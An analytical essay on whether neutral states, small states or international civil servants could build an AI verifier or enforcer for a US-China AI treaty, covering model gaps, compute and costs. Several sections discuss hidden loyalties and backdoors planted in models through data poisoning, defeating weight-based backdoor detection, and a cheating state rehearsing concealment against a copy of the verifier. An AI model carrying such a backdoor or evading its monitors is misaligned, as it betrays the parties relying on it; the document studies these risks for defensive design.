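# Whether neutral states or international civil servants could build a frontier AI system

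## What would a neutral builder make, and why would anyone want one?

Governments that sign an agreement limiting artificial intelligence (AI) need a way to check whether the others comply. Some proposals would use an AI system to do this and, in the more ambitious versions, to act against states that cheat. If the United States or China built the system, the other would suspect that it favoured its maker, so one suggestion is to have it built by a neutral country such as Switzerland, another small state, or the staff of an international organisation. But the system may need to be frontier AI, meaning AI at or near the best capability that exists at the time, and most of that comes from companies in the United States and China.

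Washington and Beijing have begun to make modest agreements on AI. After a summit in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November, in Shenzhen, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). An outsider cannot see whether a human approved a strike, so for now each government has to take the other's word for it.

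Suppose the United States and China went further and signed something like the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards smarter-than-human AI as a threat to human survival. The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total measures the size of a run.) Chinese inspectors would then want to enter American data centres, and American inspectors Chinese ones. Each host would take the visitors for spies, with some reason, because the evidence that a company is obeying the limit is mixed in with its trade secrets. Yet *Verifying International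 Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that one-sided restraint could put a state at a strategic disadvantage, so neither country could easily do without inspections. Someone might then propose that a machine carry them out.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) describes a possible arrangement in which two parties who distrust each other agree on a model and on the only answers it may give. Each feeds in its private data. The model runs in a closed environment that releases only an approved answer, and it keeps no memory afterwards. In the treaty case, the input would be a company's training logs and code, and the answer would be "within the limit" or "over the limit". Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that this is preferable to a human inspector, who would remember what they saw, because both sides can examine a program down to the byte and check that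 it passes on nothing else.

Not everyone thinks a machine is necessary. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, would put American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs and code. They argue that the companies' secrets leak to foreign states anyway, and that Americans and Russians counted warheads in each other's bases for more than two decades. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) also found that worries about inspectors near sensitive sites were manageable in the nuclear case. The analogy is loose, because reading a laboratory's code reveals far more about how to build its model than counting warheads reveals about how to build one. Even Choussat and Khoja would let inspectors search company records with "trusted external AIs", which someone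 would have to supply.

### Verifiers and enforcers

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification as giving one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. A verifier is an AI system that does only this. It might find, for example, that a certain data centre carried out a forbidden training run, and governments would then decide what to do about it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues likewise uses monitoring to find secret breaches and leaves the response to states, which can use diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans or, as a last resort, disrupt the offending project.

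An enforcer takes over part of that response. It might shut down the chips in a data centre, break into the offender's networks or command weapons, so it needs far more trust than a verifier. A state that a verifier wrongly accuses can protest, produce its records and ask for human inspectors, but if an enforcer makes the same mistake, the state has already lost its data centre. Rigging an enforcer is also more dangerous than rigging a verifier to hide one side's cheating, because whoever does it gains a weapon.

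Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) describes the boldest version of an enforcer. The essay assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It claims that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers could then set up an AI-based institution, give it the power to defend itself, and expect it to pursue an agenda, such as a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, for at least millions of years. The essay argues that machines need not age, that error correction can keep their instructions intact, and that copies in many places can survive a local disaster. Loyal AI systems could also replace the soldiers and officials whose defection often brings down human regimes.

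Rival states might want a neutral AI system because it could solve a commitment problem. Two states may both prefer a compromise to a conflict and still fail to reach one, since whichever grows stronger will be tempted to break the deal later. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests, speculatively, that they could jointly design AI systems around their shared interests and give those systems the power to enforce the deal, including military capabilities where appropriate.

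The argument depends heavily on consent. The essay argues that such an institution is feasible but does not predict that anyone will create it, and it treats agreement among the parties as a much larger obstacle than cost. It also assumes enough progress on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The powers would not have to consent to everything at once. They could start with an institution built to last a few decades, and could leave it open to change by a route they endorse, such as voting. But a large majority of them must still agree to arm it. The essay does not show that a small country or a group of officials could establish an enforcer against the wishes of the great powers. In its sketch, the rivals also design the system themselves. A neutral builder becomes useful when they are unwilling to do that, perhaps because neither wants its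 engineers to teach the other's.

A more modest design leaves each state with its own AI and has no central machine to punish anyone. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article, proposes agents that obey their own government unless an order would breach a named treaty. Before acting, such an agent would look for treaty provisions that its goal or plan might violate, work through the plausible readings of the text and, if doubt remained, consult other rules of international law or the rulings of an arbitral body. It would then estimate the chance of a breach and refuse if that chance exceeded an agreed level. This design is attractive because a state could accept constraints on its agents with less intrusive inspection by foreigners.

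Under this design, it still matters who builds the agents. A model trained to please its users may interpret the treaty in its own government's favour. The article also concedes that suspicion of deliberate bias would remain, and in some ways might grow, if a particular government supplied the model. Publishing the agents' instructions would help, but each side would still have to check that the other's agents run on those instructions and continue to do so.

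### How a frontier model is made

To train a frontier model, a developer needs thousands of specialised AI chips running in data centres for weeks or months. The chips' processing power is called compute, and multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time gives the total floating-point operations (FLOP) in a run. The developer also needs enormous quantities of data, and staff who know how to make a large run succeed. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide can contribute to frontier research.

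Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Present systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of them. Usually, the model predicts a piece of the data, then software measures the error and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. This cycle repeats many times. *Article II*, the definitions clause of a draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, uses "pre-training" for the run that first sets the weights on large datasets so that the model learns general patterns. Any later run is post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions, use tools or refuse certain requests.

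Training produces a file of weights. Running the model also takes chips, but copying the file takes only storage, and whoever copies it has the model. Nobody can read the file as a programmer reads code. Researchers can identify some of the features inside a model, but Scher and colleagues stress that no one can say with certainty why it made a particular choice. That weakens the case for a machine inspector. Harack's assurance about examining every byte holds for an ordinary program with a narrow task, but two governments could examine every byte of a frontier model and still not know what it would do.

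### Why it matters who builds it

The parties cannot tell what a model was trained to do by inspecting its weights, so it matters to them who trained it. The worst possibility is a hidden loyalty, meaning that the model was secretly trained to serve one party. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sophisticated loyalties from two cruder kinds of tampering: political bias, which shows up in routine tests, and simple backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it meets a particular trigger, such as a phrase. A model with a sophisticated loyalty needs no trigger and serves that party across many situations. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models they considered lacked the awareness and agency this would require, but thought that models might acquire them in the near future. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes test models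 that were trained to have a narrower loyalty, which black-box audits mostly failed to detect.

A verifier with a hidden loyalty could simply tend to find one country's records in order. Banerjee and Aarne are mainly concerned with intruders, who must get corrupted data past a developer's filters. A dishonest builder would not face that obstacle, because it controls the filters, chooses the data and keeps the logs. The available defences include securing the computers, auditing the data, testing the finished model and monitoring it in use, but Banerjee and Aarne consider all of them significantly underdeveloped. Until they improve, anyone relying on the verifier will have to trust the builder on some points that inspection cannot establish.

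A builder could also keep a copy of the system. If the system is frontier AI, the copy would be valuable for military or commercial work unrelated to the treaty. It could also help a state cheat. Harack notes that a state that knows the content of the tests in advance can prepare computations that pass them while defying their purpose. A state with its own copy of the verifier could revise a planned violation in private until the copy no longer detected it.

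A verifier trained to recognise only last year's training methods will miss this year's, so someone must keep retraining it. Each round of post-training is another chance to insert a loyalty after the parties have inspected and accepted the original. The builder could also delay an update that one side badly needs. The parties therefore have to trust the builder for as long as the agreement lasts. Chinese and Western researchers have started to treat developing checking tools as a diplomatic matter in its own right. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), for example, discusses what "mutually trusted R&D" on these tools would involve.

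### Who might build it

The word "neutral" sometimes describes a place that both rivals control. Harack proposes a "secure neutral data center" overseen by both sides, since existing commercial techniques for private computing were not designed to withstand an attack by a great power. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* includes a similar facility in a scheme for checking data-centre AI, which it describes as possible within a few years, given serious effort. However, joint control of a building does not settle who trains the model that runs inside it, and there are three kinds of candidate for that job.

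A neutral state stays out of other states' wars and military alliances, by law or by policy. Such a state would bring a history of not taking sides. Switzerland, the standard example, already serves as a host. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) records that the first official American-Chinese dialogue on AI took place in Geneva in 2024. Building a verifier would be much more demanding than hosting, because the builder would shape every finding the verifier made, whereas the host of a negotiation provides the rooms and has no hand in the text.

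A small state that is rich or technically strong, such as Singapore or the United Arab Emirates, need not be neutral in this sense and may have close military ties to a great power. The argument for trusting it is that it has enough money or skill to attempt the work but is too weak to dominate anybody. This argument is stronger if the state would be a verifier rather than an enforcer. A country of a few million people that controlled a system able to shut down American and Chinese data centres would no longer be weak, and the powers would have to reconsider trusting it.

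The remaining candidate is a secretariat, the permanent staff of an international organisation as distinct from its member governments. Its employees are international civil servants, who may not take instructions from any government. A secretariat has no army and no territory to defend, it answers to many states at once, and it can put people of rival nationalities in the same room to watch one another work. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, holds that self-reporting by AI developers does not replace external oversight. A secretariat that built its own verifier would have to both oversee AI and develop it, roles that *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) assigns to separate bodies. The first is an organisation that sets standards and perhaps monitors compliance, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency is one precedent. The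 second is a partnership that develops frontier AI or provides access to it, modelled on the Atomic Development Authority, which diplomats proposed after the Second World War but never created.

### Capacity and independence

To do the job, any of these builders would need compute, data, skilled people, and enough security to stop a great power from stealing or corrupting the weights. It would also need to keep treating the parties alike while relying on some of them for those resources. The danger is capture, in which a builder's decisions come to follow the interests of a power it depends on. This can happen without an order, a bribe, or even a request. For example, a government that expects its next shipment of chips from Washington may hesitate to certify a finding against an American company.

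A builder could pass either test and fail the other. If the United States gave Switzerland all the chips and engineers it asked for, Switzerland could probably train a strong model, but Beijing would have good reason to doubt the result. If an international secretariat refused every gift from a great power and used only the hardware it could afford, nobody would accuse it of serving Washington or Beijing, but its verifier might be too weak to catch either of them cheating. Help from a great power is the quickest way to acquire capacity and also the most likely source of dependence, so solving one problem may well make the other worse. How much worse depends on the terms of the help. The giver has less control over chips that the builder owns and keeps on its own soil than over chips the builder rents by the month, and a builder with several rival suppliers is freer than a builder with one.

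## How close to the best AI would an enforcer have to be?

A builder that can do the job with last year's AI needs fewer chips and engineers than one that must match the best laboratories, so it needs fewer favours from the great powers. How good the AI must be depends on the work. Reading records that a company hands over is easier than finding a data centre that a government has hidden, and finding it is easier than shutting it down against its owner's will.

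### The present gap

A neutral builder can already get an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. The strongest models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights and customers use the model over the internet. The gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones is roughly how far behind a neutral builder would start.

On general tests, the best open-weight model is about three months behind the closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that scores models of different ages on one scale, and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. On December 3 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, had 368. The best American open-weight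 model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures grow by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compares models using a cybersecurity version of the research group Epoch AI's general index, which combines many test results into one score. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored highest among open-weight models, at 160. This put it between two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading models in October scored 171. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

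The size of the gap depends on the test. GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but it is half a year behind on the combined index. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten where they were private. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, knowingly or not, for questions they have seen. A verifier would mostly face unpublished records, so the larger figure is probably the better guide.

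Even that figure is too small, because all these comparisons use closed models that are available to the public. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Mantell and Stewart report that Google DeepMind gave its partners Gemini 4 Argon about two weeks before the public got it, and the model must have existed inside the company for longer. Some American laboratories are also slowing releases because of security risks, and Z.ai at first let only selected security partners use GLM-5.3. For a builder that relies on downloads, the relevant gap is between the best model inside any laboratory and the best one on the public internet. Delays in releasing either model widen this gap, and outsiders can only guess by how much.

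### Reading declared records

Suppose a company hands over its training logs, and the parties have installed power meters and cameras in its data halls. The verifier checks whether the logs match the meter readings and the footage. If the logs show one training run that ended in March, but the meters show the chips working at full load until May, the logs are incomplete. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, so a meter reading gives a rough upper limit on how much computing a site can have done.

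A verifier would need to be reliable more than brilliant, but current open-weight models may not be reliable or capable enough to do the work alone. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, with one attempt at each and no human help. Mantell and Stewart report that closed models did best on well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis, and that open-weight models struggled even with those. A verifier would have an easier job than Epoch's models did. It would repeat one narrow task thousands of times, so its builder could train it for that task, and human inspectors could investigate every alarm before anyone acted on it.

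The inspected state might use a stronger AI to forge the logs. A verifier that judged them only by whether they looked authentic would then be fooled, but it can compare them with evidence that is harder to fake. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists several kinds, including documents from the firms that supplied the data centre and cameras that show whether anyone has moved or altered the chips. The verifier could also repeat a few randomly chosen steps of the declared run on its own chips and compare the results. Forged logs would have to be consistent with all of this. The check therefore depends more on whether anyone has tampered with the meters and cameras than on how capable the AI is.

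A system perhaps a year behind the frontier could do this job, if its builder trained it well and people reviewed its findings. That figure is a judgement, since nobody has tested it. But adding up chips and megawatts gets no harder as the frontier advances, and each new open-weight model will be better at it. A system behind the frontier could also be small enough to run on a machine that engineers from both sides had taken apart and inspected. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer chips match frontier performance within a year or less.

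### Finding what a state has hidden

A government that means to cheat will put the forbidden run in a data centre the verifier does not monitor. The larger the run, the easier it is to find. In training, an H100 manages roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, so a thousand of them would reach the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in about a month. They would draw only about 1.3 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart estimate that there are around 500 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, but a search of power grids would have to include much smaller sites to catch a run just over the limit. A run a hundred times larger would need 100,000 such chips for the same month, which is much harder to conceal.

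The cheater can also spread the work over many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concedes that this makes inspections for undeclared clusters less effective, but argues that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip since manufacture could still expose the work. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could train frontier models on the seabed, and whether heat, noise or cameras would reveal the site. In all these cases, a better model helps the enforcer search satellite images and shipping records, but it cannot find evidence that was never collected.

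The lag matters here because the cheating state is trying to defeat the verifier. If the state has stronger AI, it can use that AI to plan the concealment and test the plan against a model as good as the verifier's. A verifier searching alone would probably need AI as good as the cheater's, or very nearly as good.

The neutral verifier need not search alone, however. In the draft treaty, the United States and China each run their own verification effort, and neither may interfere with the satellites and signals collection the other uses for it. Each would use its best AI to search the other's territory and would have strong reason to search thoroughly. The neutral verifier could then test either country's accusations, which is much easier than searching a continent. If the United States named a warehouse in Inner Mongolia, the verifier would need access to the warehouse, its electricity bills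 and its delivery records. The accuser might fabricate evidence with a better AI than the verifier's, so a site visit would be stronger evidence than any image. With this help, a lag of about six months behind the best AI seems tolerable. The arrangement works less well if the accuser refuses to reveal how it knows, or if neither country chooses to look.

### Stopping a violator

If an enforcer's AI lags behind its target's, the target has time to strengthen its defences. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders with the best systems can find and fix weaknesses before weaker models can exploit them. A great power that broke the treaty would have that time against a neutral enforcer a few months behind, and the enforcer would keep finding that the weaknesses its AI could exploit had just been fixed.

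AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also suggests that the gap widens as operations get longer. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, performed about as well as closed models released four months before it. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests, and the network had no active defenders. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber operations at its release but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

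Still, some targets are poorly defended. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Many organisations install fixes late, but a government that was hiding a forbidden project and expected an attack would install them sooner or disconnect the site from the internet. So a lagging enforcer might be able to punish most countries but fail against the two that matter most to the treaty, and the countries it could punish would then have little reason to call it neutral.

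Even with better AI, an enforcer would need weapons such as missiles and aircraft to use physical force, and a small state has few of them. If the great powers lent it theirs, the makers would know how to disable them.

The parties could lower the requirement by agreeing on the means of enforcement in advance. Suppose every AI chip stopped working unless the enforcer renewed its permission each month. The enforcer would have to judge correctly whether a state had cheated, as a verifier does, and keep others from stealing the power to grant permission, but it would not have to break into anything. This would not work on chips that a state had made in secret or altered to run without permission. For those, the enforcer would again need AI at least as good as the violator's.

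### Is a follower worth building?

Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that a country gains little from a fast-follower, a developer that stays a few months behind the leaders. The essay came out in June, just after Washington had cut off access to a leading American model. If the United States keeps the best AI to itself, and that AI determines who is rich and who wins wars, the second-best AI gives a country no protection. If the best AI stays on sale, the country can import it instead of paying to develop its own. Following also becomes harder when the best models are withheld, because followers learn by using the leader's model and training their own on its answers. The leader can also use its private coding agents to speed up its own research.

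The argument is strong for a country that wants to compete, but much weaker for a verifier whose subjects have agreed to be inspected. A neutral builder could not simply buy the best American model even if it were on sale, because China would not trust the findings. Being denied access to the best models also would not make a declared training log harder to read. The treaty could oblige the powers to let the builder test their strongest models, so that it knew what kinds of forgery to expect. If the treaty did cap training, the builder would be chasing leaders that had slowed down, though it might need an exemption from the cap to catch up.

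Leicht grants that followers have some uses. They give secure access in areas where the frontier does not matter, and their owners can train them without limit on data they would not share with a foreign company. A system for reading confidential training logs fits both descriptions fairly well. But Leicht's objection applies in full when a state has not submitted to inspection, because a secret project that breaks the treaty is itself a locked frontier, and a follower is least useful against it.

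### Starting from another country's model

The cheapest way to build a follower is to download the strongest open-weight model and give it further training (post-training) for treaty work. This avoids the pre-training run, which is most of the cost of a leading model's final training. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of that final training at about half a billion dollars in 2025. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's description of its model, shows how much post-training can add. GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all of its improvement came from post-training, which more than doubled its results on tests of exploiting security flaws. Z.ai had made the base itself and had a frontier team to work on it, so a newcomer should expect smaller gains.

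Running such a model can also be cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. Once the builder has the file, nobody else can alter it or take it back.

The licence may still restrict how the builder uses the model. Abecassis and colleagues point out that Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibits most military applications, which might rule out using them for an enforcer but not for a verifier. They also expect security agencies to press for an end to open releases as the models become more dangerous. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights this summer and decided against it. If open releases ended, a builder would still have its old base model but would fall behind the frontier,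 which would matter least for reading logs.

The builder can see some of what it inherits from the base model. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber and dangerous biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An enforcer that built on such a model would need to add safeguards, and AISI warns that anyone who has the weights can often reverse those safeguards easily. Because the base model is public, a cheating state could download it and practice against something close to the verifier, even if the builder kept its own additions secret.

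Hidden behaviour is the harder problem. The maker might have trained a loyalty into the base model, or an outsider might have put one there without the maker's knowledge. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. That is too few to notice in a training set of ordinary size. Black-box audits mostly failed in Lamerton and Roger's tests, but checking the training data turned up the planted examples. However, someone who downloads a model usually gets no training data to check. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with its full data recipe. A Swiss public consortium has released a model with its weights, data and code, so full publication is possible.

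A builder can sometimes find a backdoor by examining the weights themselves. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that compares a suspect model with a trusted earlier copy and can often identify part of the trigger phrase without running the model. A builder could use it to check whether someone has tampered with its verifier since the last inspection. The method is much less useful for a base model from abroad, because the builder may not have an earlier copy it has reason to trust. The paper also shows that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

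Nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements that any trained expert could repeat, but no measurement of an AI model's weights is yet as widely accepted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recalls that the Soviet SS-20 missile, which a 1987 treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25. Inspectors could tell them apart using such measurements.

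A builder would therefore have to use a base that it could not certify, and limit the damage a hidden loyalty could do. It could, for example, build one verifier on a Chinese base and another on an American base, and send every disagreement between them to human inspectors. The American base would be about six months behind the frontier, by Raschka's count. Inspectors should also recheck a random sample of the sites that both verifiers cleared, because nobody would complain about a violation that both missed.

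### The minimum for each task

To check declared records, an enforcer needs at least a good open-weight model no more than about a year old, a specialist team to train it further, and inspectors to check its work. It needs enough chips to post-train and run the model, but it doesn't need to do a frontier training run. To test the powers' accusations, it needs a model close to the best open-weight one available, and it must replace the base model every few months for as long as the treaty lasts. An enforcer that relies on controls already built into the chips could use similar AI but would need far better security.

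An enforcer that searched unaided for a great power's hidden project, or tried to disable it by cyber attack, would need an AI system at least as capable as the best in any laboratory, including unreleased models. No downloadable model is that capable, so the enforcer would have to run its own laboratory and keep it at the frontier.

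## Could a neutral or small state get enough computing power?

Switzerland has already trained a large language model on its own supercomputer. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released the model, Apertus, in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The paper *Apertus*, by Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, describes a small version and a large one. The large version has 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. It was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

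The supercomputer, Alps, has 10,752 Nvidia chips of the same generation as the H100. The training run used up to 4,096 of them at once, lasted about three months and took more than 6 million chip-hours, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026). On average, it used about 2,700 chips, or a quarter of the machine. At $2 an hour, roughly the rent for an H100, the chip time was worth about $12 million.

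Getting the chips to work together was harder than paying for them. Alps serves many kinds of science, including climate simulation, and a single job that occupied thousands of chips for months exposed faults that smaller jobs had not. At first the training speed varied widely, partly because other users' jobs competed for the same disks, so the engineers moved the training data to faster storage. Computers crashed because of a Linux bug that programmers had fixed in 2022 but that remained in the newest version approved for Alps. A fault in one of Nvidia's compilers made large jobs almost certain to fail at startup. When researchers checked which websites allowed crawling, they generated so much traffic that it set off internet providers' alarms for attacks.

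The team solved these problems. With all 4,096 chips running, each processed about 723 tokens per second, and coordinating so many reduced efficiency by only about a fifth. But the team depended on suppliers for some of the repairs. Engineers from industry helped to trace a network fault that delayed messages between chips, and four of the paper's authors work for Nvidia or for HPE, which built Alps. The team also filtered the post-training examples with a classifier based on Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. That is harmless in a research model, but anyone building a treaty verifier would have to show that the filter had not favoured China.

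### How good is Apertus?

Apertus was well behind the leading models when it came out. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses it, estimates that it lags the best American models by about two years (Swissinfo, *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). In the Apertus team's own tests, the 70-billion-parameter model also scored well below open-weight models of similar size, particularly in programming, mathematics and reasoning.

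Version 1.5, which CSCS (2026) announced on July 24, can interpret images and audio as well as text, and it is better at reasoning and using software tools. Artificialy told Swissinfo that the model still trails other open-weight models on tasks with several steps. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, found its answers more useful than before but still behind those of commercial models in faithfulness, which is how far the sources support every part of an answer. This is a problem for a verifier, whose findings have to rest on a company's records. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says that Apertus is not meant to compete with private companies' frontier models. Version 2.0 is due in 2027.

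Some of the lag comes from the project's principles. The team trained Apertus only on openly available data and left out websites whose owners objected, even if the objection came after the data was collected. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a government-backed programme that has adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Swissinfo that truly open developers have to do without some data, which makes their models perform worse. In return, American and Chinese experts could search the training data for planted examples.

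Even a verifier that only read declared records would probably need to be within about a year of the frontier, and Apertus is further behind than that. A neutral builder could start from a stronger foreign model that it cannot fully inspect, or try to train a better model of its own.

### Apertus and the largest training runs

To estimate the size of a training run, multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens, and then by six. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the weights. For Apertus:

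6 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

Training Apertus took six times as much computing power as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows. Under that treaty, a neutral state would need an exemption to train even a model like Apertus.

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of produced Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in 2025. It used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, some 80 times as much as Apertus's run. At Apertus's efficiency, a run of that size would take about 480 million chip-hours. Alps would supply 94 million chip-hours a year if every chip ran day and night, so the run would take about five years, during which Switzerland's other scientists could not use the machine.

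Better engineering could shorten the run. Epoch AI estimates that xAI needed 246 million H100-hours, about half as many as Alps would need at Apertus's efficiency. If the Swiss matched xAI's efficiency, the run would take about two years and seven months. Epoch's estimate for xAI is uncertain because it relies on the company's vague public statements. Epoch also estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months. Even 40,000 is almost ten times the number of chips that Apertus used at its peak.

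A training run that lasts for years is a poor investment because chips and training methods improve in the meantime. A developer who starts later with better equipment can finish first and have a better model. Epoch AI estimates how long a run is worth making from the pace of these improvements and the growth of budgets. A builder that wants a model of Grok 4's size while it is still useful therefore needs a bigger computer that can finish training sooner.

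The leading developers no longer publish the size of their training runs, so there may have been larger ones since Grok 4. The largest runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued for a year after Grok 4, the largest run would now be about 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which would take the entire Alps supercomputer 25 years.

However, many of the best models seem to need far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a statement by Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released this year used no more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, including post-training, and that many used considerably less. A commenter points out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions that used more. Alps could do a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, about 16 times the size of Apertus's, in a year.

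If the figure is right, small states are closer to the frontier than the Grok 4 comparison suggests. But backslashN sees it as bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, since a cheating state could also train a dangerous model on a fairly small cluster. Lower computing requirements would make it easier for Switzerland to build a capable verifier, but the verifier would also have to monitor more places.

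### Research takes more than the final run

Before the run that produces a finished model, a developer tests ideas in smaller runs, generates artificial training data and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026) found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs accounted for 9.6% of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, which is also Chinese.

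Denain and Wu took the two Chinese companies' total spending from the companies' IPO filings. They estimated the cost of the final runs from the models' estimated FLOP, the speed of the chips and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The results are rough. For example, MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models. But all three companies, which differ greatly in size, spent most of their research compute on work other than final runs.

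The final training run can shrink while research spending rises. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet its spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. At the prices Epoch AI used for Grok 4, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP costs about $100 million. By comparison, Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, which is more than $100 million a day, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Much of that pays for serving customers, but the price of one run is still a poor guide to the cost of staying at the frontier.

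Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five largest American developers were using in December 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same processing power. The table also includes Alps, with each of its chips counted as one H100, and Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, as of August 2026 (Epoch AI, *Colossus 2*).

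| User or site | H100-equivalents | Multiple of Alps |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alps | 10,752 | 1 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 57 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 93 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 103 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 111 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 147 |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 162 |

The estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's figure could be between about 1 million and 2.5 million. A treaty builder would also need less compute than these companies because it would not have to serve a billion customers. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to run its products, but the other half, for research and training, was still about 80 times the capacity of Alps.

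A builder content to follow the leaders could skip some of their experiments by reading their publications, studying how their models behave or simply learning that something is possible. Denain and Wu therefore expected followers to use a larger share of their compute for final training runs. Their evidence is inconclusive, because MiniMax fits the pattern but Z.ai does not. Both companies still spent far less on research compute than OpenAI, which spent $5 billion in 2024. Over a year, MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai spent $216 million, excluding the cost of hardware Z.ai owns.

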